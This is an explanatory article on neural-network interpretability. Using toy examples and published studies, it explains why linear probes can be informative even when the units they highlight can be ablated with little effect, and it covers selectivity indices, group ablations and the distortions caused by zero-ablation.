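# Why linear probes help explain neural networks when the units they highlight can be removed with little effect

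## Linear probes, ablation and the puzzle they create

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out what information that activity contains. For example, in a network that sorts photographs into classes such as "junco" or "bookcase", the probe takes numbers from somewhere in the middle of the network and uses them to predict the class or some other property, such as how far away an object is. In ablation, researchers remove part of the network and measure how its behaviour changes. The two methods often give conflicting results, because researchers can remove many of the units that stand out in a probe and see little change. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) raised the puzzle of why probes help anyone understand a network that can do without those units.

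### Units, layers and directions

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list. Each position in the list is a unit (often called a "neuron"), and the number at that position for a given input is the unit's activation. A typical unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer gives the right answers.

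Convolutional networks, a common type for images, apply each small detector at every position in the picture, producing a grid of numbers called a feature map. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) count each feature map as one unit in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*.

A toy layer of three units will do for most of what follows. Suppose it has these activations on four images:

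| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bird, bright light | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Bird, dim light | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Other object, bright light | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Other object, dim light | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 1 responds to brightness, and its activation is one point higher when the image contains a bird. Unit 2 responds to brightness but not to birds. Unit 3 responds only to birds, but it does not respond to the one in dim light.

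Each row of the table is a point in a space with one axis per unit. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of units. Unit 3 alone is a direction, and so is "unit 1 minus unit 2". This difference equals 1 for both birds and 0 for the other two objects, although neither unit alone separates the birds from the rest. Real networks often store information in such combinations. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes how a concept typically corresponds to a pattern across many units, while each unit takes part in the patterns of several concepts.

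### How a linear probe works

For a property with two values, such as bird or no bird, a linear probe computes a score:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights with one entry per unit, w·h is the sum of each activation times its weight, and b is a constant. A positive score means "bird". To train the probe, a researcher runs labelled images through the network, records h for each, and adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels. The network's own weights do not change. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on images that were not used to train it.

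In the toy layer, the probe that separates the two classes by the widest margin has w = (2, −2, 0) and b = −1. It gives both birds a score of 1 and the other two objects a score of −1.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) gave linear probes their name and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Its probes handle many classes at once, with one row of weights per class and a softmax function that turns the scores into probabilities. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error on validation images fell from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent after the last block of layers, with almost no increases along the way. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to two 2015 papers, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that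 represent words. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this line of work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a large catalogue of the information present in activations.

A property is decodable from a set of activations if a probe predicts it better than chance on held-out inputs. This alone doesn't show that the network learned the property in training, because a probe can also do well on an untrained network. When Alain and Bengio probed a small digit-recognition network before any training, the random early layers alone cut the probe's error from 8 to 2 percent. For this reason, as Belinkov explains, some researchers compare a probe's results with those of the same probe on a randomised copy of the network, and others compare them with always guessing the most common class.

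In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) fitted a linear probe for depth to a vision transformer. This network divides a picture into 196 square patches and represents each patch with 768 numbers at every layer. It had learned only to classify images, from labels that contained no distances. Yet a probe with 769 parameters (768 weights and a constant) used the numbers at layer 8 to estimate the distance to the contents of each patch, with an average error of about 0.88 metres. On a copy of the network with random weights, the error was about 1.12 metres. Sanghavi suggests that even the random copy beats a constant guess because things near the bottom of an indoor photograph tend to be closer, and the network receives the position of each patch. Only the difference between the two errors is evidence of something the network learned.

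### Ablation of a unit and of a direction

To ablate a unit, a researcher overwrites its activation while the network is running and lets the later layers compute with the altered list. The causal importance of the unit is the size of the change in the network's behaviour. There are several choices for the new value. Take unit 1 on the bright bird, where the layer's activations are (3, 2, 4):

- Setting the unit to zero gives (0, 2, 4).
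- Setting it to its mean over all four images, 1.5, gives (1.5, 2, 4).
- Copying its value from another input, say the other object in bright light, gives (2, 2, 4).

The choice of replacement value matters because a value that the unit rarely takes can disrupt later layers, regardless of what information the unit carried. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, Morcos and colleagues found that setting feature maps to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means, though the mean might seem the gentler option. They used zero in all their main experiments, as did Hayne and colleagues. Copying the unit's value from another input at least guarantees a value that the unit really takes. In activation patching, the researcher copies the value from an input that calls for a different answer and checks whether the output shifts towards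 that answer.

Ablating a direction takes one more step. Let w now be a direction of length 1. The formula

h' = h − (h·w)w

measures how far h extends along w and subtracts exactly that much, leaving everything at right angles to w as it was. In the toy layer the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, is (1, −1, 0)/√2. Removing it turns the bright bird's (3, 2, 4) into (2.5, 2.5, 4). Units 1 and 2 are now equal on every image, so the probe calls everything "not a bird". Unit 3 has not changed at all.

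The meaning of an ablation result depends on what the researcher measures afterward. When Sanghavi removed the depth direction at layer 8, the depth probe's average error rose from about 0.88 to 1.60 metres, while removing a random direction did not change it. This shows that the probe's estimate depends heavily on one axis, but not whether the network's classifications depend on depth, because the error measured is the probe's own. Testing that requires running the altered activations through the rest of the network and scoring its output. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, describes this as a default step in probing work, with researchers taking a large drop in the network's accuracy as evidence that it used the direction and a drop near zero as evidence that it did not.

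### What it means for a probe to highlight a unit

Probing papers speak of the units that a probe "identifies" or "finds important", and the phrase covers at least three different things.

It can mean that the unit belongs to a group from which a probe can decode the property. Hayne and colleagues use this sense when they fit a probe to a whole group of units and record its accuracy. Units 1 and 2 of the toy layer form such a group, but a probe on units 1 and 3, or on 2 and 3, cannot classify all four images correctly.

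A unit can also count as highlighted because it has a large weight in the probe. Barez and colleagues credit Dalvi and colleagues (2019) with using these weights to extend probing to individual units.

It can also mean that the unit is selective, which means it responds much more strongly to one class than to the others. Measuring selectivity requires only the unit's average activation for each class, not a probe.

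In the toy layer, a unit's selectivity does not predict its probe weight or the effect of ablating it. Unit 3 is the most selective of the three units, averaging 2 on birds and 0 on everything else, but its probe weight is zero. Unit 2 has the same average on birds as on other objects, so it is not selective, but its weight is as large in magnitude as unit 1's because the probe needs it to subtract the brightness. Suppose the next layer also computes "bird" as unit 1 minus unit 2. Then ablating unit 3 changes nothing, while ablating unit 2 makes a bright non-bird object score higher as a bird than a real bird in dim light does.

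The three senses of importance also pick out different units in trained networks, though the differences are less extreme. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) ranked the 768 units in layers of multilingual BERT, a language model, by their relevance to grammatical attributes such as tense and gender. They used three rankings that correspond closely to the three senses. The first ranked units by probe weight. The second built up a group by adding, at each step, the unit that most improved a classifier. The third used the difference in a unit's average activation between classes, such as masculine and feminine words. They then compared the top 100 units from each ranking across 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. Three random sets of 100 would share fewer than two units on average, and the actual rankings always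 shared more. Some units were therefore important in all three senses, but the lists still differed substantially. The rankings by probe weight and by difference in averages usually agreed most closely, which makes sense because both favour units that separate the classes.

### The puzzle

With the terms in place, the puzzle that Hayne and colleagues posed comes down to three claims:

1. Probes highlight selective units.
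2. Ablating selective units does little to the network.
3. Probes nevertheless help explain what the network does.

Hayne and colleagues found that, in four image classifiers, the groups of units with the highest probe accuracy lay in the most selective regions. But Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's class selectivity poorly predicted the damage from ablating it. In most of the cases that Antverg and Belinkov studied, zeroing 200 to 400 of a layer's 768 units left the model's error rate unchanged. Probes can still help explain how a classifier works. Alain and Bengio used them to show that the classes become easier to separate layer by layer, although the training objective applies directly only to the last layer.

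The claim that units can be removed with little effect needs the most qualification. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing a single unit tends to significantly harm performance on some classes, even when overall accuracy barely changes. Removing a direction can also have a large effect where removing single units does not. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), ablating one direction for sentiment removed 76 percent of a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that removing the direction of a probe for truth changed a language model's behaviour on 18.1 percent of statements.

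The three claims are consistent as stated, but they conflict if we assume, as is easy to do without noticing, that a probe explains a network by identifying the parts the network uses. On that assumption, removing the highlighted units should break the network. If it doesn't, the probe has identified the wrong parts and should not help explain the network. Belinkov traces the problem to how probes are trained. The researcher trains the network first, then trains the probe on the network's recorded activations, and the network's original task plays no role in this second step. A probe's success therefore shows that the activations correlate with a property, but not whether the network uses that property.

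In one experiment, Antverg and Belinkov selected the 50 units in layer 2 of multilingual BERT whose average activations differed most between masculine and feminine Spanish words. When they set these units to zero, the model's error rate was 1 percent, and none of the errors was a word in the wrong gender. When they instead pushed the same units towards the averages for the other gender, 37 percent of the model's predictions became the right word in the wrong gender. The push also caused other errors, bringing the total error rate to 49 percent. The ablation alone would have suggested that these units were unimportant. However, for the highest-ranked units, the push was larger than the natural difference between the averages, so the result shows that the units can change the model's output when pushed hard, but not that the model normally depends on them.

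The puzzle has four possible answers, and more than one can be true of the same network. Hayne and colleagues propose that some of the units a probe highlights are also units the network needs, and that probes are useful to the extent that the two sets overlap. A second possibility is that researchers misread the weights, because a large weight can belong to a unit that hardly varies or to one that only cancels out a disturbance, like unit 2 in the toy layer. A third is redundancy, where the network uses the information but holds it in several places, so removing one unit or direction leaves the rest available. Finally, the information may be a by-product that a probe can read but the network never uses. Millière and Buckner compare this to the way someone with the right instruments might work out a word from the ripples its letters made when they fell into a pond.

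## Class selectivity and the effect of removing selective units

The claim that removing selective units does little to a network comes mainly from experiments in which researchers removed one unit at a time and measured performance on the whole task. When researchers later removed groups of selective units and measured performance on the property those units respond to, they often found large drops.

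### The selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues measured class selectivity with an index adapted from neuroscience. To compute it for a unit, a researcher first averages the unit's activation over the test images of each class. (For a feature map, this includes averaging over all positions in the map.) The index compares the highest class average, μ_max, with the average over all the other classes, μ_rest:

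selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

The units in these networks never output negative numbers, so the index lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 when a unit's average output is the same for every class and 1 when the unit is active for only one class.

Two units from the toy layer show how it works:

- Unit 3 averages 2 on birds and 0 on other objects, so its selectivity is (2 − 0) / (2 + 0) = 1.
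- Unit 1 averages 2 on birds and 1 on other objects, so its selectivity is (2 − 1) / (2 + 1) = 1/3.

A unit with a low score can still carry information about the classes. For example, a unit with an activation of 1 for five classes out of ten and 0 for the other five divides the classes perfectly into two halves, but μ_rest is 4/9 and the selectivity is only 0.38. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated their experiments with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the class in general, and got similar results. The index also stays the same if all of a unit's activations double, so strong and weak units can have equal scores. This matters for Hayne and colleagues' overlap explanation.

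### Removing one unit at a time

Morcos and colleagues compared the selectivity of units with their causal importance in three networks: a small one that classifies handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. They ablated single units and recorded how much the network's loss, a measure of its error, rose on test images.

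In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the rankings match perfectly. Removing a highly selective unit often had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective feature maps tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective feature maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

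Differences between layers partly explain the negative correlation. Selectivity rises from the early layers to the late ones, while ablation does more damage in the early layers. Pooling all the layers therefore makes selective units look harmless to remove, even if selectivity has no bearing on importance within a layer. When Morcos and colleagues computed the correlation layer by layer, the early layers accounted for nearly all of the negative relationship. It is safer to conclude that in later layers, where most of the selective units are, selectivity does not predict how much removing a unit reduces the network's overall performance.

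In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Bolei Zhou and colleagues measured how removing a unit affects accuracy on each class. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on photographs of 365 kinds of place. One unit, a feature map in the last convolutional layer, responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. The test set has the same number of images for each class, so a loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

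Many other units behaved like the bed unit. In the three AlexNet layers that Zhou and colleagues plotted, every single-unit ablation reduced overall accuracy by less than 1 point. Yet in the last convolutional layer, more than half of the ablations reduced accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, and the largest drop was 50 points. With 365 classes, the worst-hit class will usually lose some accuracy by chance. As a control, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's axes at random and ablated single directions in the rotated space. Ablating these directions reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class less than ablating units did.

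Selectivity helps predict this narrower kind of damage, but it isn't clear how well. Zhou and colleagues describe a particularly strong relationship between a unit's selectivity and the loss on its worst-hit class. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018), a review that shares two authors with the original experiment, gives a correlation of only about 0.22 in magnitude. It notes that some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

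Selectivity is more informative about which classes are harmed by removing a unit. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes, which class its removal would harm most. The classifier was right for 38 percent of units from networks it had not seen in training, compared with about 0.3 percent for random guessing.

A unit's weights are a better guide to its overall importance. Of the attributes that Zhou and colleagues tested, only the total size of a unit's weights correlated with a larger loss of overall accuracy when the unit was removed. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise reports that the distribution of a unit's incoming weights indicates its importance. In that study's networks, some units mattered for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none.

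### The sentiment neuron

The best-known selective unit in a language model is the "sentiment neuron", which Radford and colleagues described in 2017. They trained a recurrent network, which reads text in order and updates a list of numbers as it goes, on about 86 million Amazon reviews. One of these numbers, or units, strongly predicted whether a review was positive or negative.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, fitted linear probes for sentiment to the network's final state on four sets of reviews. They used all the units, then all except the sentiment neuron, then the sentiment neuron alone:

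| Reviews | All units | Without the neuron | Neuron alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
| Customer reviews | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| IMDB | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

Removing the sentiment neuron never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 points, and on one dataset accuracy rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest then removed units in order of their probe weight, starting with the largest. The last hundred or so units, which had the smallest weights, still did as well as the sentiment neuron alone. They also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most of these sets did better than the neuron. This comparison favors the sets, because a probe with 100 inputs has much more information to use than a probe with one.

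These results measure how well sentiment can be decoded, although they are often cited as evidence that the sentiment neuron is unimportant. Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new probe after each deletion, so the probe could learn to read sentiment from the remaining units. Its success shows that the network's final state encodes sentiment redundantly. They did not test whether the network predicts text any worse without the neuron.

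The result can differ when researchers don't retrain the classifier after the removal. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) removed a direction for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant something is) from three language models, using random directions as the control. A sentiment classifier trained on the unaltered activations then became less accurate. This measures the classifier's answers rather than the models' own. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, which did test the model's own answers, removing a sentiment direction at the commas alone cut accuracy on film reviews by 18 percent. Both experiments removed directions rather than individual units, so they don't settle how much a single sentiment unit matters.

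### Training networks to avoid selectivity

Ablation has a limitation that no choice of measure can fix. It shows what happens when a network loses a unit that was there throughout training, but not whether the network had to learn such a unit in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training. Image classifiers normally learn by reducing a loss that measures their classification error, and Leavitt and Morcos added a second term:

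loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

The average covers the units in each convolutional layer and then the layers. If α is negative, selectivity adds to the loss, so training pushes it down. If α is positive, training pushes it up. They trained 20 networks for each setting. These are some of the results for networks with reduced selectivity:

| Network and images | Reduction in average selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
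| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 times (0.35 to 0.22) | up from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | about 3 times (0.35 to 0.12) | no significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | about 2.5 times | no change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 times | down about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | about 5 times | down 0.5 points |

Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy in all three types of network. In ResNet-18, even the smallest increase that Leavitt and Morcos tried significantly reduced accuracy, and the strongest setting lowered it to about 25 percent.

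Penalizing selectivity in single units could shift it to combinations of units. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most selective directions they could find. These directions also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where their selectivity hardly changed. This suggests that, in the other layers, selectivity had not simply shifted to combinations of units. Layers so close to the output may need to separate the classes in some direction, regardless of how selective their single units are.

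The experiment shows that a convolutional network can learn to classify images well with very little selectivity in its units. It does not show that an ordinary network makes no use of its selective units, because a network trained under the penalty can learn another solution during training, while a network that loses its selective units afterwards has no chance to adapt.

### Removing groups of selective units

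Leavitt and Morcos point to a conflict in the earlier evidence. In 2018, Amjad and colleagues confirmed that removing selective units one at a time has little effect, but their results from removing units cumulatively suggested that selectivity is beneficial. Three more recent studies removed groups of selective units and compared the effect with that of removing random groups of the same size.

In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) trained AlexNet on unlabeled ImageNet photographs using contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell each image from all the others while treating altered copies of one image as the same. They looked for units that respond selectively to faces, bodies, scenes or written words. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than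 to each of the other kinds of image. To measure recognition, they trained a linear classifier on the network's output to name the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and did not retrain it after the ablations. Before any ablation, the right class was among the classifier's five best guesses for 61.5 percent of images.

When Prince and colleagues set all the face-selective units to zero, this accuracy fell by an average of 53.2 points on the ten most affected classes. These included several dog breeds and objects that often appear with people, such as seat belts. Removing the scene-selective units instead raised accuracy on the same ten classes by 2.4 points. They identified the most affected classes on one set of images and measured the losses on another, so the large drop is not due to selecting classes that did badly by chance.

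Activity in the intact network also predicted the damage. The more strongly a class activated the face-selective units, the more accuracy it lost when they were removed, with a correlation of −0.61 across the 1,000 classes. The groups of selective units were large. In one late layer, 36 percent of the units were selective for one of the four categories. But the correlation was still −0.54 when Prince and colleagues removed only the most face-selective 1 percent of units in each layer.

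The control experiment removed the same number of random units from each layer. The losses no longer varied meaningfully between classes, and their correlation with activation fell to nearly zero. The original pattern of losses must therefore come from the choice of units. The control does not establish that the face-selective units matter more than random ones for overall accuracy.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, ran a similar test on seven language models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject, with 1,000 pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they used half of the pairs to find the 1 percent of units whose activations differed most clearly between the grammatical and ungrammatical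 sentences (768 of 76,800 units in GPT2-XL, the smallest model). They then set these units to zero and measured how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in the other half of the pairs.

Accuracy fell by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 points when Kryvosheieva and colleagues removed a random 1 percent of units. The loss varied widely between models. Gemma lost 20.91 points and Mistral 12.72, while the other five, including DeepSeek at 0.76, lost 3.9 on average. Replacing the units' activations with their means instead of zero also did more damage than removing random units, so the effect does not depend on setting them to zero.

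Some of these units serve several kinds of agreement. The sets for subject-verb agreement, determiner-noun agreement ("these books") and agreement between pronouns and the words they refer to shared 15 to 23 percent of their units with each other, but only 6 to 8 percent with the sets for other phenomena. The ablations tested each set on its own phenomenon, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues say further experiments are needed to establish how much the shared units matter for agreement as a whole.

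*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono, 2026) removed far smaller groups of units, from an audio model with 36,864 units. The paper measured selectivity by how often a unit is active for each class, not how strongly. From these frequencies it computed an entropy, which is zero if a unit is active for only one class and highest if it is active equally often for all of them. In recordings of acted emotions, it found 22 units specific to both anger and happiness. Setting these units to zero lowered accuracy on anger and happiness, while accuracy on the other emotions fluctuated slightly. Removing 22 random units had smaller, scattered effects.

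Kawamura and colleagues used the same method on music. When they removed 26 units specific to both classical music and jazz, the model became better at recognising country and pop. Removing 26 random units changed nothing, so the selective units did affect the output, but the reported change was an improvement on other genres rather than a loss on classical music or jazz. They suggest that the model had relied on these units too much and made mistakes as a result.

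### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure damage. The same ablation makes the bed unit look unimportant by overall accuracy but very important by accuracy on youth hostels. Morcos and colleagues measured performance on the whole task, while all three group studies looked for losses on particular classes or on a particular point of grammar.

The effect also depends on how many units are removed. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five units whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points on average, and with ten units it fell by more than 40. Removing random sets of units made a negligible difference. But they chose the units by how much removing them reduced accuracy, not by their selectivity, so the result shows that a class can depend heavily on a few units, but not that selectivity identifies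 them.

Removing a large group of units also does not guarantee a large effect. Antverg and Belinkov could often zero hundreds of units in multilingual BERT with no effect, while Kawamura and colleagues got a targeted effect from 22 of 36,864 units. One difference is that Antverg and Belinkov worked within a single layer, whereas Prince and colleagues and Kryvosheieva and colleagues removed units from many layers at once. But Prince and colleagues found much the same pattern of losses when they removed face-selective units from just one late layer, so the number of layers cannot be the whole explanation.

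Depth can also distort the comparison with random units. If the selective units are mostly in layers where removing any units greatly reduces performance, removing them will do more damage than removing units drawn at random from the whole network, even if their selectivity is irrelevant. Prince and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the same number of random units as selective units in each layer. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe their control only as a random 1 percent of units, so layer differences could account for part of the gap between 7.61 and 1.68 points.

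The definition of selectivity probably doesn't matter much. When Prince and colleagues repeated their test with units that responded at least twice as strongly to faces as to any other category, the correlation between activation and damage was again −0.61. Such units have a selectivity index of at least 1/3, like unit 1 in the toy layer, so this definition is close to the one Morcos and colleagues used. The feature the units are selective for may matter more. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for single output classes and warned that their findings might not extend to broader features. Faces are a broader feature, and units that respond to them can affect many classes.

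The puzzle's second claim, that removing the highlighted units has little effect, therefore holds for a single selective unit when the measure is overall accuracy. This has little to do with selectivity, because Zhou and colleagues found that removing almost any single unit made only a marginal difference. The claim is usually false when a group of units is removed and the network is tested on the property they respond to, although DeepSeek and the music experiment are exceptions.

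Selectivity is an unreliable guide to which units matter. Many highly selective units contribute little even to performance on individual classes. In the language models, the phenomena that activated the same units most consistently were not the ones on which performance fell most when those units were removed. A probe that highlights selective units will therefore pick out some that matter to the network's performance and some that can be removed with little effect.

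## The overlap explanation and the experiment behind it

Hayne and colleagues suggest that probes are useful because of this mixture. Their evidence comes from four image classifiers, in which they compared the units probes highlight with the units the networks need. To judge this evidence, we first need to know how much two unrelated lists of units would overlap.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

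Suppose a layer has n units. A researcher lists the k units that rank highest for a probe and the k units whose ablation does the most damage. If the two rankings have nothing to do with each other, each unit on the first list has a probability of k/n of also being on the second. The first list has k units, so the expected number of shared units is

k × (k/n) = k²/n

Two lists of 100 units drawn at random from the same 1,000 would share 10 units on average, and about 95 percent of such pairs would share between 5 and 15. Two lists with 30 units in common would overlap three times as much as chance predicts, although 70 units on each list would still be missing from the other.

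Longer lists share more units by chance. Two random lists of 500 units out of 1,000 share about 250, so finding that half the units match would not be evidence of a connection. In general, random lists of k₁ and k₂ units out of n share k₁k₂/n units on average.

### Probing and ablating groups of units

Hayne and colleagues worked with groups of units because removing single units usually does little, and because no one could test every possible combination. They took four networks already trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For AlexNet they used 2,500 images from 50 classes, such as "junco" and "brain coral". For the other three networks they used 8 classes. They treated each class in turn as the target and carried out the same steps in each layer:

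1. They computed every unit's average activation on the target class and on a random selection of other classes.
2. They placed the unit on a plane with two axes. Selectivity is the difference between the two averages, and magnitude is the unit's average activation over all images.
3. They divided the units into four strips of equal size by selectivity, and each strip into four cells of equal size by magnitude. This made a 4×4 grid in which every cell held a sixteenth of the layer's units.
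4. They fitted a separate linear probe to the units in each cell and recorded how well it predicted the class.
5. They set all the units in one cell to zero, ran the network, and measured the damage. They then did the same for the other cells.

They measured damage using the network's ranking of the classes from most to least likely. If the network ranks "bookcase" second for a picture of a bookcase before the ablation and 302nd after it, the rank deficit for that picture is 300. The cell's score is the average deficit over the pictures of the target class.

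A rank deficit shows changes that accuracy misses, but a larger average deficit doesn't always mean a larger drop in accuracy. If the correct class falls from first to second place on all 50 pictures, the average deficit is only 1, although the network gets every picture wrong. If the correct class instead falls 500 places on one picture and stays first on the other 49, the average deficit is 10, but accuracy falls by only 2 percentage points.

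The definition of selectivity also differs from the index that Morcos and colleagues used. Their index divides the difference between the averages by the sum, while Hayne and colleagues use the difference alone. Consider three made-up units:

| Unit | Average on target class | Average on other classes | Difference | Midpoint of the two averages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 | 36 | 4 | 38 |
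| B | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 4 | −4 | 2 |

A and B are equally selective when measured by the difference. On the index used by Morcos and colleagues, computed from the same averages, B scores 1 and A only 0.05. A unit in the "most selective and most active" cell of the grid can therefore be unselective by that index. The difference also grows with the size of the activations, while the index, which is a ratio, does not. This may explain why Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity rises with depth, while Hayne and colleagues describe early units as typically more selective as well as more active.

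### Where probes did well and where ablation did damage

Probes were most accurate on the cells at the two ends of the selectivity scale. Units at one end respond more strongly to the target class, and units at the other respond more strongly to everything else. Both kinds are informative, because a unit that turns off for juncos separates them from other classes just as well as a unit that turns on. Accuracy also tended to rise with depth.

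Ablation identified a much smaller region. Ablating the cell whose units were both the most selective for the class and the most active generally caused far larger rank deficits than ablating the cells next to it. The change between cells looked abrupt.

The size and location of the damage varied between classes. For "bookcase", removing the most selective and most active cell in AlexNet's third convolutional layer produced a deficit of nearly 300 ranks. For "junco", no deficit exceeded 60, and the most damaging cell was in the layer just before the output. Hayne and colleagues caution against comparing scores between layers, because layers differ in width, so a sixteenth of one layer may contain many more units than a sixteenth of another. They also chose the number of cells by hand.

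The pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16, where few other cells mattered. In ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, removing the same cell still did the most damage, but removing others could also cause large deficits. In MobileNetV2, cells with high magnitude were consistently important.

Hayne and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations to a standard mean and spread, may distribute class information over more units. Morcos and colleagues had similarly found that CIFAR-10 networks trained with batch normalisation had less selective feature maps and withstood the removal of many feature maps better than networks trained without it. Hayne and colleagues name MobileNetV2 and VGG16 as the networks that use batch normalisation, but the standard VGG16 has none, and its damage was concentrated in one cell. ResNet101 does use it, so the suggestion fits the results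 better if they meant ResNet101.

The grid suggests why earlier studies found such a weak link between selectivity and importance. If only one of the four cells in the most selective strip matters, an analysis that considers selectivity alone averages one large effect with three small ones. Averaging can also hide differences within a cell, which contains 256 units in a layer of 4,096. Zhou and colleagues showed that a class can depend heavily on about ten units, so a few units in a damaging cell may cause nearly all the damage.

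Hayne and colleagues compared the probe and ablation results as heat maps and described the relationship as weak. They did not count shared units, compute a correlation or compare the overlap with chance. As a rough calculation, suppose the probe highlights all of the top and bottom strips, which is 8 of the 16 cells, and ablation highlights one cell in the top strip. The overlap expected by chance would be 8 × 1/16, or half a cell. The actual overlap is one cell, which is twice that and the largest possible. Even so, seven-eighths of the units that the probe highlights lie outside the cell that ablation highlights.

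This supports their description of a partial overlap. The damaging cell also appeared in the same corner for many classes and in all four networks, which would be very unlikely if probe accuracy and damage were unrelated. But the calculation uses whole cells, so the overlap between individual units could be larger or smaller. Researchers have since measured overlap more directly in language models.

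### How setting units to zero can exaggerate the damage

Zeroing a very active unit is a larger change than zeroing a barely active one, even if both carry the same information. This difference alone could produce much of the pattern in the grid.

Return to units A, B and C, and suppose for simplicity that each always takes its average value for the class. The next layer computes a score for the target class:

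score = A + B − C − 38

A positive score means that the network gives the target class as its answer. Each unit contributes a difference of 4 between the target class and the others, and a probe on any one of the three would classify every image correctly. Here is what ablation does, with each unit's mean taken over equal numbers of target and other images:

| Ablation | Score on target class | Score on other classes |
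| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 | −6 |
| A set to zero | −34 | −42 |
| B set to zero | 2 | −6 |
| C set to zero | 6 | −2 |
| Any one unit set to its mean | 4 | −4 |

Every ablation narrows the gap between the two scores from 12 to 8, so each removes the same amount of information about the class. But Hayne and colleagues measured rank deficits only on images of the target class. On those images, zeroing A, which is selective and active, lowers the score by 40. Zeroing B, which is selective but only weakly active, lowers it by 4, and zeroing C, which is selective against the class, does not change it. This pattern of damage matches their results. Setting the units to their means instead lowers the score by 2 in every case.

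Another problem is that a rank deficit computed on the target class misses the harm from removing unit C. The unit is already at zero when the target class appears, so setting it to zero cannot affect those images. Removing it raises the scores of the other images from −6 to −2, which moves them closer to a false alarm.

Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes two ways an ablation can do harm. "Deletion" is the loss of the information a component carried. "Spoofing" occurs when the replacement value passes false information to later layers, for example by making one input look like another. In the table, the narrowing of the gap reflects deletion, and most of the fall from zeroing A reflects spoofing.

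To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant value that does the least damage. Any constant removes all information about the input, so they attribute the extra damage from a worse constant entirely to spoofing. They tested this on the language model GPT-2-small. In each test sentence, two people go to a shop, one gives something away, and the model has to name the other. They ablated whole attention heads and MLP blocks, which are much larger than single units. For the median component, the best constant did 33.0 percent as much damage as the mean and 11.1 percent as much as zero, so about nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from the choice of zero.

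Other work on language models also questions the use of zero as a replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it arbitrary and repeats its main experiments with means. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives a reason specific to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each component adds its output to a running total that later components read, so an unusual value from an irrelevant component can disrupt the relevant ones. When that study used zeros, it had to keep more components to preserve the model's performance.

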